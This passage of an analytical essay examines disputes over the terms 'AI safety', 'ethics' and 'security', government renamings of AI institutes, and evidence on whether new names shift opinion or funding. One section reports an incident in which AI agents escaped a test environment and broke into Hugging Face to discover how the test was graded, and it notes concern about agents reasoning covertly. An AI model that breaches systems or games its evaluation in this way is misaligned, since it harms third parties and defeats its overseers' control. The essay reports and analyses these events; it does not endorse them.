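This is a good objection to longtermism, but it does not refute concern about extinction. About eight billion people are alive today, so a 1% chance of losing them is an expected loss of 80 million lives, even without counting future people. Someone who cares only about the living could still make preventing extinction a priority if the probability were close to that. Safety researchers reply that their critics dismiss the risk without good arguments, and that if the risk is real, working only on present harms is like rearranging deckchairs on the *Titanic*.

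The distraction argument also requires the two causes to compete. Müller and Spielkamp mention $336 million that Open Philanthropy has spent on AI safety, but a funder motivated by fear of catastrophe might otherwise have spent that money on pandemics, not biased software. Competition for attention is easier to test. In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, in which reading about existential risk from AI did not make people less worried about its immediate harms. Those experiments covered only the public, though, and a parliamentary committee with one afternoon for AI does have to choose between the two topics.

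### One meaning of "safety", or several?

Part of the dispute is over who may use the word "safety". Bristow and colleagues report an objection to reserving the word for extinction risks, because this implies that someone wrongly arrested after a computer error has not suffered a safety problem. They also criticise "ethics", since longtermism is an ethical view too, and "alignment", which can make discrimination sound like a minor technical fault.

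In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose a single broad concept, under which research belongs to AI safety if, and only if, it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and use of AI. Many people in the field define it similarly when asked, but then talk as though only future catastrophes counted. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think this narrower usage separates work that belongs together. A language model produces hate speech for the same reason it produces bomb-making instructions, namely that it learned from text containing both. Most technical safety research also already uses present systems, even when it aims to prevent future disasters.

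Harding and Kirk-Giannini want AI ethics and AI safety research to share conferences, and they want companies to stop running separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. Someone worried about catastrophe might fear that work on preventing it would lose priority under this arrangement. They answer that this work would still come first if it were the best way to reduce harm, though they suspect that it would not come first.

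Harding and Kirk-Giannini's argument that a broad concept of AI safety would reduce more harm is weaker than it looks. They compare an imagined community that ranks projects purely by how much harm each would prevent with communities that exclude some projects in advance. The first naturally does better, but a broad name does not make anyone rank projects that way. Companies may favour harms that are cheap to fix and popular to mention. David Krueger complained that the widening of "AI safety" and "alignment" made AI look safer than it is, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini do not show how a still broader concept would avoid this. They do identify a similar danger in the narrow concept, which a company can use to talk about future disasters while it resists rules for its current products.

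Engineers who work on aircraft, railways and power stations were using the word "safety" before AI researchers were. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) argues that AI researchers have confused safety with getting a system to do what people intend. Engineers would call the intended behaviour a system requirement. Safety is about harm to others, including harm from a system that does exactly what its designers wanted. For instance, a self-driving car may have a requirement to get into the correct lane before a turn. A separate safety requirement forbids it to cross a lane boundary if this would force another law-abiding driver to brake, accelerate or swerve too sharply. A car could always meet the first requirement and still cause crashes.

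Khlaaf concludes that alignment is not part of safety. This is convincing for alignment in Paul Christiano's sense, since an AI that tries to do what a poisoner wants is aligned with the poisoner. It is less convincing for research on preventing a takeover, because a machine that seizes power harms others. Her point also undermines Yudkowsky's remark that engineers have no separate theory of "bridge safety", because safety engineering is a discipline with its own standards, and its practitioners ask how a working system could harm bystanders.

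Harding and Kirk-Giannini reject any definition that would limit AI safety to engineering, because it would exclude proposals for laws and philosophical work on whether intelligent machines would seek power. Khlaaf can welcome philosophers and lawyers into the field and still object that a company should not describe a model as safe merely because it follows instructions.

Keeping "ethics" and "safety" as separate names also has advantages. Even Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition of safety excludes some important questions, such as whether a company has any right to make a decision about someone, and what it owes to people it has already harmed. If a court's software wrongly keeps a man in prison, fixing it protects later prisoners but does not compensate him. Separate names also make neglect easier to notice, because a company cannot hide the loss of its ethics team inside a growing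 safety department. Bristow and colleagues, who want the two communities to cooperate, suggest giving different teams in one institution responsibility for different concerns. This seems more practical than a merger, and it does not require settling the dispute over terminology.

### "Safetywashing" and the statement against Anthropic

As "safety" became more valuable to companies, critics adapted the old accusation to "safetywashing". In 2024 Richard Ren and colleagues used the word in the title of a study of safety benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. Several of them worked at the Center for AI Safety, a research and campaigning organisation in San Francisco. They measured the general ability of dozens of models with tests of knowledge and reasoning, then checked how closely scores on each safety benchmark correlated with it. Many correlated closely, and also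 rose with the computing power used in training. A company could therefore train a bigger model, which it wanted to do anyway, and present the better score as progress on safety.

Such a score may still reflect a real benefit, since a model that knows more medicine may give less dangerous advice, but it cannot show that safety research was responsible. Ren and colleagues proposed defining AI safety research by goals that can be measured separately from general improvements in ability. Unlike most attempts to narrow a term, their definition comes with a test that outsiders can run.

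On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety criticised Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public and whose reputation depended on the word "safety". In *The MisAnthropic Statement*, the signatories accuse the company of using "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public while it races to build AI that can improve itself. They say that it has weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for regulation that serves its own interests, and that it is "not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports that the organisers point to Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral commitments to pause development. In an earlier newsletter, *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security*, the Center had warned that when companies loosen such commitments, development speeds up and gives them a reason to loosen more.

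The Center for AI Safety's press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), says that the Center "joined" a coalition. But six days later, in the Center's newsletter, *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote that the Center had led the statement, which by then had more than 1,000 signatories. The share sale went ahead the day after the statement appeared and raised a record sum of over $81 billion, so any effect the statement had on investors was too small to prevent this.

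The signatories would not agree on what a safe AI company is. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, fears human extinction. Rumman Chowdhury, who declared the term "ethics" dead in 2019, has spent her career on present harms. Guillaume Verdon campaigns for faster AI development. Several others run AI companies and may be glad to see a competitor criticised. All of them could sign because "not a safe AI company" is vague. The same vagueness makes "safety" useful in advertising, and here it helped unite critics against a company that advertises its safety.

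Khlaaf, now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, had already made a different case against Anthropic. In AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she says that its policies always paid too much attention to distant catastrophes and too little to harm from existing chatbots. In her view, the company was giving up a "veneer of safety" that it had used in marketing. The Center makes nearly the opposite complaint, since it takes Anthropic's warnings of catastrophe seriously and asks why the company does not act on them.

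Before the statement appeared, a departing researcher accused Anthropic of gambling with people's lives, and the company defended its record. A spokesperson says in City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* that Anthropic has some of the strongest safeguards in the industry and has always been open about the risks. The company pointed to its tests for dangerous abilities in biology and cybersecurity, and to its policy on when to slow down or strengthen safeguards.

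An outside comparison gives Anthropic some support. The Future of Life Institute, the think tank behind the 2023 open letter, grades companies on current harms, existential safety and four other subjects. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index*, Anthropic came first of nine companies and led in five of the six subjects, but its overall grade was only a C+. The recommendations in the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) include reversing "the backsliding on pause commitments". Max Tegmark, the institute's founder and chair, signed the statement against Anthropic four months later. His signature is consistent with the index, since ranking first does not mean that a company is safe.

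## When governments remove the word "safety"

In 2025, companies still wanted the word "safety" in their advertising, but the British and American governments removed it from the names of the institutes they had set up to test advanced AI models for dangers. The institutes' staff did not choose the new names, unlike Drexler, MIRI and the deep learning researchers, who had chosen their own.

Researchers who rename their field have to persuade colleagues to use the new name, and colleagues may ignore it, as they ignored "zettatechnology". When a government renames its own institute, the name takes effect at once, because the government employs the staff, sets the budget and decides what they study. It may also end some of the work, or it may change only the name. The announcement can look much the same either way, so it is useful to compare the government's stated reason with what then happened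 to the institute's remit, staff, budget and publications.

| Body | Original name | Name given in 2025 | Latest name in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| British institute | AI Safety Institute | AI Security Institute (February) | Unchanged |
| American institute | AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (June) | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence |
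| Network of institutes | International Network of AI Safety Institutes | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (December) | Unchanged |

### Britain drops bias and keeps the rest

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, said in 2023 that the new AI Safety Institute would explore all the risks of AI, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in the next government, renamed it the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected a focus on serious risks "with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

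Kyle removed bias from the remit, where Sunak had put it, but he and his department gave different accounts of how much would change. He insisted that the institute's work "won't change", while the department said it would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Kyle's statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), said the name matched priorities the team had "always focussed on", and that its work "doesn't centre on" deciding what counts as bias. This doesn't rule out work on the subject, because an institute can study something without centring on it.

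Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of technology, said he was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut out bias. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and said it was unclear whether anybody still had a plan to deal with these harms. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact called the change "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations".

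Kyle answered that his department handled bias elsewhere, through a funding competition called the Fairness Innovation Challenge and through its work on AI assurance. That division of labour is reasonable on paper, whether or not bias counts as a safety issue. But the institute says on its website that it has priority access to the leading models, which a researcher who wins a fairness grant may not get.

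The rest of the institute's remit stayed the same or grew. Kyle created a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, and told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country. The remit still included the risk that most worries people like David Krueger: Kyle wrote that danger might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. He cited the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence led by Yoshua Bengio.

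Kyle said the new name matched what the public expected of the institute, but the timing suggests that Britain may also have been accommodating Washington. Days earlier, at an international AI summit in Paris, the American vice president, JD Vance, had said that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) reported his remark and the British renaming side by side. Britain and the United States had both refused to sign the summit's declaration. Britain complained that the declaration did not deal with the harder questions about national security, which fits the reason Kyle gave. Nothing published settles how much each motive counted.

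By 2026 the institute had recruited more than 100 technical staff, and its annual budget was roughly $80 million, about eight times that of its American counterpart. These figures do not cover its staff or budget before the renaming, but they suggest that its sponsor did not want to close it quietly.

### An American institute with a series of names

The American institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department, nearly lost its staff before it was renamed. On the first day of Donald Trump's second term, in January 2025, the federal personnel office suggested that agencies consider firing employees on probation. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the US AI Safety Institute* (2025) explains that these were people recently hired, transferred or promoted, who are much easier to dismiss than other officials. Most of the institute's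 staff were on probation because the institute was new.

In February, Axios' *NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff* (2025) reported that probationary staff throughout NIST expected to lose their jobs at any moment. It prematurely described the AI Safety Institute as "gutted"; Axios later wrote that the institute had narrowly avoided the major cuts. A rule about length of service put the staff at risk, so renaming the institute would not have protected them.

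In March, NIST sent the institute's outside research partners a new cooperative agreement. *WIRED* first reported the change. According to Biometric Update's *As Trump’s AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked*, NIST told the partners to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives. The instruction followed a federal policy shift towards eliminating what the administration called "ideological bias" in AI.

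These scientists remained partners of the AI Safety Institute for another three months, although it did not want them to use the term "AI safety". The list also included terms from both of the communities that had kept their distance from each other for years. "Responsible AI" had been a cautious replacement for "AI ethics", acceptable to banks and consultancies, but it was now as unwelcome as the other terms on the list. Someone choosing a name to satisfy companies could hardly have foreseen which words an administration would object to.

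Officials apparently decided what the renamed AI Safety Institute would do before they decided whether to keep "safety" in its name. Shortly before the renaming, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* reported on a draft press release that gave the body largely the same responsibilities as before, including work with other countries. In June, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, instead announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also with largely the same responsibilities. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* lists evaluating models for risks, writing security guidance, developing voluntary standards and making voluntary agreements with companies.

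Lutnick's stated reason fits these duties badly. He said that "censorship and regulations" had been used under the guise of national security, and that innovators would no longer be limited by such standards. But the institute had relied on companies' voluntary cooperation, so it had few limits to lift, and he promised in the same statement to keep AI systems secure to "our national security standards". Fortune (2025) reported that he had also praised NIST's scientists and their understanding of AI at his confirmation hearing a few months earlier. In his case, the stigma seems to have attached to the word "safety" and to the previous administration that had used it.

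Axios suggested that the administration's funding for NIST would be a better guide to its priorities than the name. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the centre for 2026. That June, a committee of the House of Representatives voted unanimously to establish the centre in law, with $20 million a year and another new name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called the sum insufficient. He proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A body without "safety" in its name could evidently attract support from both parties, but Axios had described similar support for the old institute, so the new name may have made little difference.

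The centre nevertheless fared worse in 2026. In April the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular models performed, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story, adds that officials recently asked the staff to report informally to a White House office.

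Critics of that arrangement fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings that the AI industry dislikes. Others think closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. OpenAI, whose models the centre would test, has also asked for the centre to get more funding. The centre's silence about its results matters more than the loss of the word "safety", because outsiders cannot check evaluations they never see. But the silence began about a year after the renaming, and the turnover of directors is at least as likely to have caused it.

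### "Super Intelligence" by order

The centre's latest name comes from a dispute over the word "artificial" rather than "safety". In July 2025 Trump complained that he couldn't stand the name "artificial intelligence", because the technology was "not artificial, it's genius". In December he tried out "supreme intelligence", and in September 2026 he opened a poll on his social network with several alternatives. Days later he told the United Nations that American documents would now say "Super Intelligence", or SI. Hendrix (2026) traces this history in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* and thinks the campaign reflects Trump's wish to appear dominant.

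The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order of 29 September, requires agencies to use "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows. Agencies "will not acknowledge" the old term. Existing laws keep their wording, as Free Press Journal's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes, so an official may have to write "SI" in a report about a statute that says "artificial intelligence". The order required the new term before it had a legal definition, and gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft one, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*.

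Several companies went along with the new term, "SI". Elon Musk said he would rename SpaceX's AI unit SpaceXSI, and Mark Zuckerberg used the term on a call with investors. In November, when a reporter asked the homeland security secretary whether an AI error had grounded every flight in the country, he replied, "We call it 'SI' around here." Hendrix thought the secretary almost seemed to be joking.

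The order is an unusually direct case of capture, and it also dilutes the term. Under it, the word Bostrom used for an intellect far beyond human ability also covers spam filters. American officials who want to discuss the danger Bostrom described now need another term, because their documents use this one for technology that already exists and that the government supports.

### The network follows its members

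The international network began in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government said in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* that the name changed because the network's priorities were evolving with the technology.

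The same announcement makes the change look smaller. It says the network has worked since its foundation to agree on ways to measure and evaluate what advanced AI can do, which nearly matches the new name. It mentions no new money or staff. The network may have changed its name simply because two of its most prominent members were no longer called "safety institutes". "Measurement" also names a method without naming a purpose, so governments worried about extinction or about falling behind China could all send delegates.

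After the American renaming, *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable Tech Innovators*, an article in Tech Policy Press, argued that the United States centre was more interested "in capture" than in collaboration, and that this put the network's future in question. It also warned that the turn to national security in both countries would affect what researchers studied. The network has survived with the United States still a member, but that does not show whether the research has changed. Because the network is devoted to testing methods, it has no particular reason to examine which harms its members have stopped testing for.

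The network's publications are certainly technical. In Seoul in July 2026, it completed its first best-practice guide for outside evaluators, on how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable and draw out a model's full abilities. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes related papers from individual members. Canada's paper, for example, discusses how much evaluators should disclose and recommends withholding details that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The institutes in Canada and Singapore still call themselves AI safety institutes, so members have not had to give up the word.

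### Alignment research under a security heading

A few months after its renaming, the British institute started the Alignment Project, a fund for research on keeping advanced AI under human control. By February 2026 the fund had more than £27 million for about 60 projects in eight countries. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, and Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business and several charities also contributed, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Some of these funders make the systems whose alignment the researchers study.

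The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* lists two questions for applicants. How can people stop an AI system from doing things that threaten "our collective security", even if it tries to? And how can they design systems that do not try? Without the phrase about security, both questions would have fit in MIRI's 2014 research agenda. Much of the change in wording is relabelling to suit the sponsor. The institute still openly uses the older word, as in "AI security and safety" on its *Grants* page.

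Ministers defended the project mainly on economic grounds. At the launch, the UK government said that solving alignment would help keep Britain competitive and remove one of the largest barriers to AI adoption, a lack of trust. The announcement also quoted Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, who called alignment "one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time". Ministers and the chief scientist could support the same research without agreeing on why it mattered, which is how Rip and Voß describe an umbrella term working.

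The Alignment Project is the best evidence for the view that the new name protected the old work. A British government that wanted to sound tough on crime and friendly to industry could fund research on an AI takeover because it was classed as security. Britain had done something similar in 1983, when the name "intelligent knowledge-based systems" let officials fund AI without mentioning it. Some work lost its place in each case, machine learning under the 1983 name and research on bias under "security".

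It is harder to show that the research *needed* protecting. In his letter, Kyle committed the institute to studying danger from the models themselves, and a government that took this danger seriously might have paid for alignment research whatever the institute was called. The American case does not help much, because the American centre had only about an eighth of the British institute's budget and the two governments differed in many ways besides vocabulary.

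The project's future is also less secure than its first year suggested. In February 2026 the government promised a second round of grants for that summer. The AI Security Institute later wrote on the project's website, *The Alignment Project*, that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants.

### Two meanings of "AI security"

Engineers usually distinguish safety from security by asking whether anyone intends the harm. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) applies this distinction to AI with an example from communications. Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line. To detect accidental errors, she adds a checksum, a short number calculated from the message. Bob repeats the calculation and checks whether the numbers match. This doesn't protect against deliberate changes by Eve, because she can calculate a new checksum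 for the altered message. To detect Eve's changes, Alice needs a code calculated from both the message and a secret key that only she and Bob have.

Lin and colleagues define AI safety as avoiding unintended harm, and AI security as withstanding deliberate attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operation. A self-driving car may be safe in ordinary traffic but easy to hack, while a medical system may keep its data secure but be unsafe because it is biased. They argue that funders who confuse the two will misdirect money, since error-correcting codes do not stop attackers and cryptography does not remove bias.

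The British institute uses "security" for something else, the security of the country. Its remit cuts across the engineers' distinction.

| Problem | Category under Lin and colleagues' definitions | Place in the British institute's 2025 remit |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies a company's model | Security | Not among Kyle's examples |
| A criminal tricks a model into helping with fraud | Security | Included |
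| A model pursues a goal its makers did not intend | Safety | Included |
| A medical model gives worse advice to some groups | Safety | Not a focus |

The report that Kyle cited on danger from the models themselves also uses "security" in the narrower sense. Lin and colleagues quote its definition as resilience to "technical interference", such as cyberattacks and leaks. By that definition, the risk Kyle cited is a matter of safety, which is perhaps why the report has "safety" in its title.

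Some researchers now use "AI security" in both senses. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 20 leaders from industry, government and research to rank what the field should do. Its list of top priorities begins with a national strategy to deter other countries from stealing or sabotaging AI. The list also includes tamper-proof hardware for storing models, limits on what AI agents may do, and research on how an AI might attack the computers it runs on, which is close to what others call alignment or control research. One co-author, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, also advises the Alignment Project.

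Gekker and colleagues include a shared terminology among the field's needs, and their own list shows why. They also disclose that some of them work for companies that could profit from the recommendations. One of these, Irregular, sells the kind of security testing for which the paper recommends standards, so "AI security" is already a commercial product. The conflict of interest does not make the recommendations wrong, and independent reviewers examined them with it in mind.

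### Who has authority over an AI that breaks out

In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet during a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how the test was being graded. The incident is hard to classify under any definition based on intent. It was a security failure because Hugging Face suffered a deliberate intrusion, but it was also a safety failure because OpenAI had built agents that did something it did not want, so both professions have a good claim to be in charge.

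Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, report that AI safety researchers have largely seen these incidents as a crisis of alignment that will get harder to resolve as agents learn to reason covertly. Someone trained in cybersecurity is more likely to start with how the agents reached the internet and why nobody cut them off. Kapoor and Narayanan, who think of AI as a powerful but normal technology, look for a middle ground. In October, Booth (2026), in *AI Safety and Cybersecurity Should Be Allies. Instead, They're at Odds*, described the two communities as clashing over how to keep AI under control and who gets to decide whether it is safe.

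The question of who decides came up in the US Senate on 16 September, when Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and the researcher Ajeya Cotra briefed senators on AI's dangers at the invitation of Bernie Sanders. Lee (2026), in *Secure What Is Already Here*, objected that nobody in the room represented cybersecurity, digital forensics or incident response, the fields that investigate break-ins. The complaint was fair, because the summer's most alarming evidence consisted of break-ins.

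Lee's argument against the forecasts is weaker. Hinton had said a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not unreasonable", and Lee asked why, then, nobody was cashing in their retirement savings. But someone who believes Hinton still has a 90% chance of needing the money.

The practical disagreement is over what would fix the problem. If the agents' motives are incidental, better isolation, narrower permissions and faster detection should be enough, and cybersecurity has decades of experience with all three. If the motives matter most, isolation only delays the problem, because a more capable agent will find a gap that its makers missed. Most laboratories will presumably want to work on both isolation and motives. But a regulator has to decide whose tests a company must pass, and the term "AI security" leaves unclear which profession should write them.

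### "AI resilience"

The newer term "AI resilience" avoids this quarrel by being broader still. It has no obvious opponents because it does not accuse a company of being unsafe or suggest that anyone is attacking. *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (Woollaston, 2026) reports that searches for the term in Britain rose by 4,500% in a year, though a percentage that large usually means that very few people were searching before.

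More than 50 experts gave Woollaston their views for the article, and they did not entirely agree on what the term means. Most defined it in terms of their own discipline. To people who manage backups, it means restoring a system after an AI agent has deleted something. To a security team, it means treating each agent as a new kind of user whose identity needs checking. To governance specialists, it means having records that will satisfy a regulator. A company could do well at any one of these and badly at the others.

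Woollaston reports that the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI". That is much more than alignment researchers have ever had, and several hundred times the size of the Alignment Project. But when OpenAI first announced a $25 billion commitment in October 2025, it also covered health research, so the amount for resilience alone may be much smaller. The commitment is also a promise of future spending.

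"Resilience" also shifts responsibility from the developer, who under most senses of "safety" should build a system that does no harm, to the hospitals, banks and governments that must cope when one does. Both aims are sensible. But an AI company has an interest in which one receives more attention, and the largest funder here controls such a company. Because "AI resilience" has no agreed definition, the foundation's choice of grants will probably do more to determine its meaning than anything the 50 experts say.

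## Does a new name by itself change money or opinion?

New governments renamed the British and American AI institutes, and "deep learning" caught on while the method was improving, so nobody can separate the effects of the new names from the effects of those changes. Survey researchers can avoid this problem by asking the same question with one of two names, chosen at random for each respondent. They have done this most often with "global warming" and "climate change".

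### "Global warming" or "climate change"?

The best-known of these experiments is by Schuldt, Konrath and Schwarz (2011), in *"Global Warming" or "Climate Change"?*. In spring 2009 they surveyed 2,267 Americans. Some read that the world's temperature may have been going up for a century, which people sometimes call "global warming", and the rest read that it may have been changing, which people sometimes call "climate change". Both groups then said whether they thought this had been happening.

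Overall, 67.7% of respondents believed in global warming and 74.0% in climate change. Nearly all of the difference came from Republicans, of whom 44.0% believed in global warming and 60.2% in climate change. About 87% of Democrats believed in it under either name. More educated respondents were no less sensitive to the wording, though they were not necessarily experts on climate.

But the experiment changed two things at once. A cold winter is an argument against rising temperatures but not against changing ones, so some Republicans may have been answering a different question. In October 2016, Schuldt and other colleagues simply asked some people whether "global warming" was really happening and others whether "climate change" was. The gap among Republicans remained but was little more than half as large.

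In *“Global warming” versus “Climate change”*, Soutter and Mottus used the original wording to survey people in the United States, Britain and Australia. Their figures, reported in The Psychologist's *Researchers once found that people believe in “climate change” more than “global warming”* (2020), show almost no difference between the two terms.

| Survey | People asked | Believed in "global warming" | Believed in "climate change" | Gap among Republicans or conservatives |
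|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schuldt and colleagues, 2009 | 2,267 | 67.7% | 74.0% | 16.2 points |
| American follow-up, 2016 | 1,461 | 80.9% | 85.8% | 8.9 points |
| Soutter and Mottus, published 2020 | 5,717 | 88.0% | 88.8% | No significant gap |

The last survey was large enough to detect a gap like the one in 2009, if it had still existed. Belief had also risen, so a name could change fewer minds. Another American replication, *Shifting views on “global warming” and “climate change” in the United States* (2020), found no effect on belief either. But respondents attributed "climate change" to natural causes more than they did "global warming", so a campaigner who chose "climate change" to win over doubters might have weakened the case for cutting emissions.

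Stefkovics and Zenovitz (2023), in *Global warming vs. climate change frames*, surveyed about 30,000 people in 30 European countries by telephone. More of them believed in climate change than in global warming, but the "global warming" version of that question never used the phrase and instead asked whether the temperature had been increasing. In the other questions, where only the name changed, people were equally worried and equally likely to blame human activity whichever name they heard. The harm they expected differed slightly, but this difference disappeared in a simpler statistical test. Left-wing and right-wing voters reacted alike.

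Stefkovics and Zenovitz also describe an earlier American experiment in which Republicans thought "climate change" was more serious and Democrats thought "global warming" was. If that is right, a new name can win allies in one group while slightly reducing concern in another, without changing the average.

More dramatic names have done no better. The Conversation's *If you want Americans to pay attention to climate change* (2024) describes a survey of 5,137 Americans, who were less familiar with "climate crisis", "climate emergency" and "climate justice" than with the older terms, and less concerned about these issues when the newer terms were used. *Climate change terminology does not influence willingness to take climate action* (Goldwert, Doell and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments with 6,132 people, the first in 63 countries. The choice of term made no difference to what people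 were willing to do.

The largest effect in this literature, 16 points, appeared in one party in one country, in response to a flawed question, and had disappeared about a decade later. By then most people had heard both terms many times and had made up their minds about the issue itself. A name probably matters more when people know little else about the subject.

### The same software under different names

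Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, described decision-making software to laypeople and varied only what they called it. In two studies, with 397 and 622 participants, the term changed how complex people thought a system was and how they evaluated its use. A survey about "algorithms" and one about "AI" may therefore get different results even if public opinion has not changed. The studies don't show how engineers would react, since engineers can ask how the software works.

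Nobody seems to have published a similar experiment on "AI safety" and "AI security". The closest study is *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), which tested messages about AI risk on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. This is discouraging for the name "AI existential safety", but the messages described different dangers, so the study provides little evidence about the effect of changing only the label.

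### Internet names and share prices

Investors have reacted much more strongly to new names than survey respondents have, even though they have more reason to check what a name refers to. In *A Rose.com by Any Other Name*, Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau (2001) studied companies that changed to internet names, mostly ending in ".com", during the boom of the late 1990s. Over the ten days around the announcement, their shares gained about 74 percentage points more than the market's movements would predict. The gain was similar whether or not the company did much business on the internet.

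Cooper and colleagues saw no later decline and described the increase as permanent. But they were studying a boom, which ended when internet shares crashed in 2000. In a 2005 follow-up, Cooper, Rau and others found that after the crash, investors rewarded companies for removing references to the internet from their names. The value had come from investors' mood, and Rau says on his website that in hot markets they buy firms with "even a vague connection to the hot industry".

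Name changes do not generally raise share prices. *What's in a Name?* examined 107 Australian companies that changed names between 1995 and 1999, some to internet names, and found some evidence that their shares did worse than expected, especially after major changes.

These studies are a loose analogy for research fields. Investors may rationally buy a share even if they know the company's new name is empty, because they can profit if a more enthusiastic buyer pays more for it, but a grant officer cannot resell a grant. A higher share price also puts no money into the company unless it sells new shares, whereas a research group needs money it can spend. Companies also choose when to announce a new name, so some may have waited for a week when they had other good news.

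Mutual funds are a slightly closer comparison, because investors move money into them. In 2005 Cooper, Huseyin Gulen and Rau reported that funds which renamed themselves after a fashionable investment style took in about 28% more money over the next year than would otherwise be expected. The funds' performance did not improve, and those that kept their old investments attracted as much extra money as those that changed them.

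### Taking words out of grant summaries

American scientists have repeatedly removed words that might cost them funding. In 2003 some members of Congress attacked NIH grants for research on sex and HIV. The NIH received a list of more than 250 grants, reviewed them all and cancelled none. For *The Chilling Effect*, Kempner (2008) interviewed 30 of the researchers involved and surveyed 82. About half had removed "red flag" words such as "gay", "AIDS" and "needle-exchange" from later applications, often on the advice of NIH officials. One told her, in a passage Metro Weekly reprinted, "I do not study sex workers, I study women at risk".

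That researcher relabelled the work, but 17% of those surveyed dropped studies altogether. The rewording cannot have saved the grants on the list, because the NIH had already upheld them. It may have helped later applications, but Kempner could not test this without a comparable group of researchers who kept the old words.

Climate scientists did the same under the first Trump administration. NPR's *Climate Scientists Watch Their Words, Hoping to Stave Off Funding Cuts* reported in 2017 that "climate change" was appearing less often in the summaries of National Science Foundation grants and that scientists seemed to be writing "extreme weather" instead. The decline was much steeper under the second Trump administration. According to the climate news site Grist, the number of grants mentioning "climate change" fell 83%, from 889 in 2023 to 148 in 2025, while "extreme weather" became more common.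 Grist attributes the drop partly to fewer approvals and partly to rewording, but a word count cannot show how much each contributed. Trent Ford, the state climatologist for Illinois, said in an article reprinted by Government Executive (2026) that he now uses terms like "weather extremes" in his proposals.

The NIH itself asked for much of the rewording in the research it funds. Its guidance of 4 March 2025 covered awards that contained language about diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) but did not support DEI activities. Officials were to ask for a new version without that language before releasing money. *Still funded, no longer counted* (Xie, Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared two years of summaries for 37,790 awards that continued into 2025. Of the 5,461 summaries that had contained words the NIH later screened for, 39.7% lost all of those words in a year, compared with 0.08% the year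 before.

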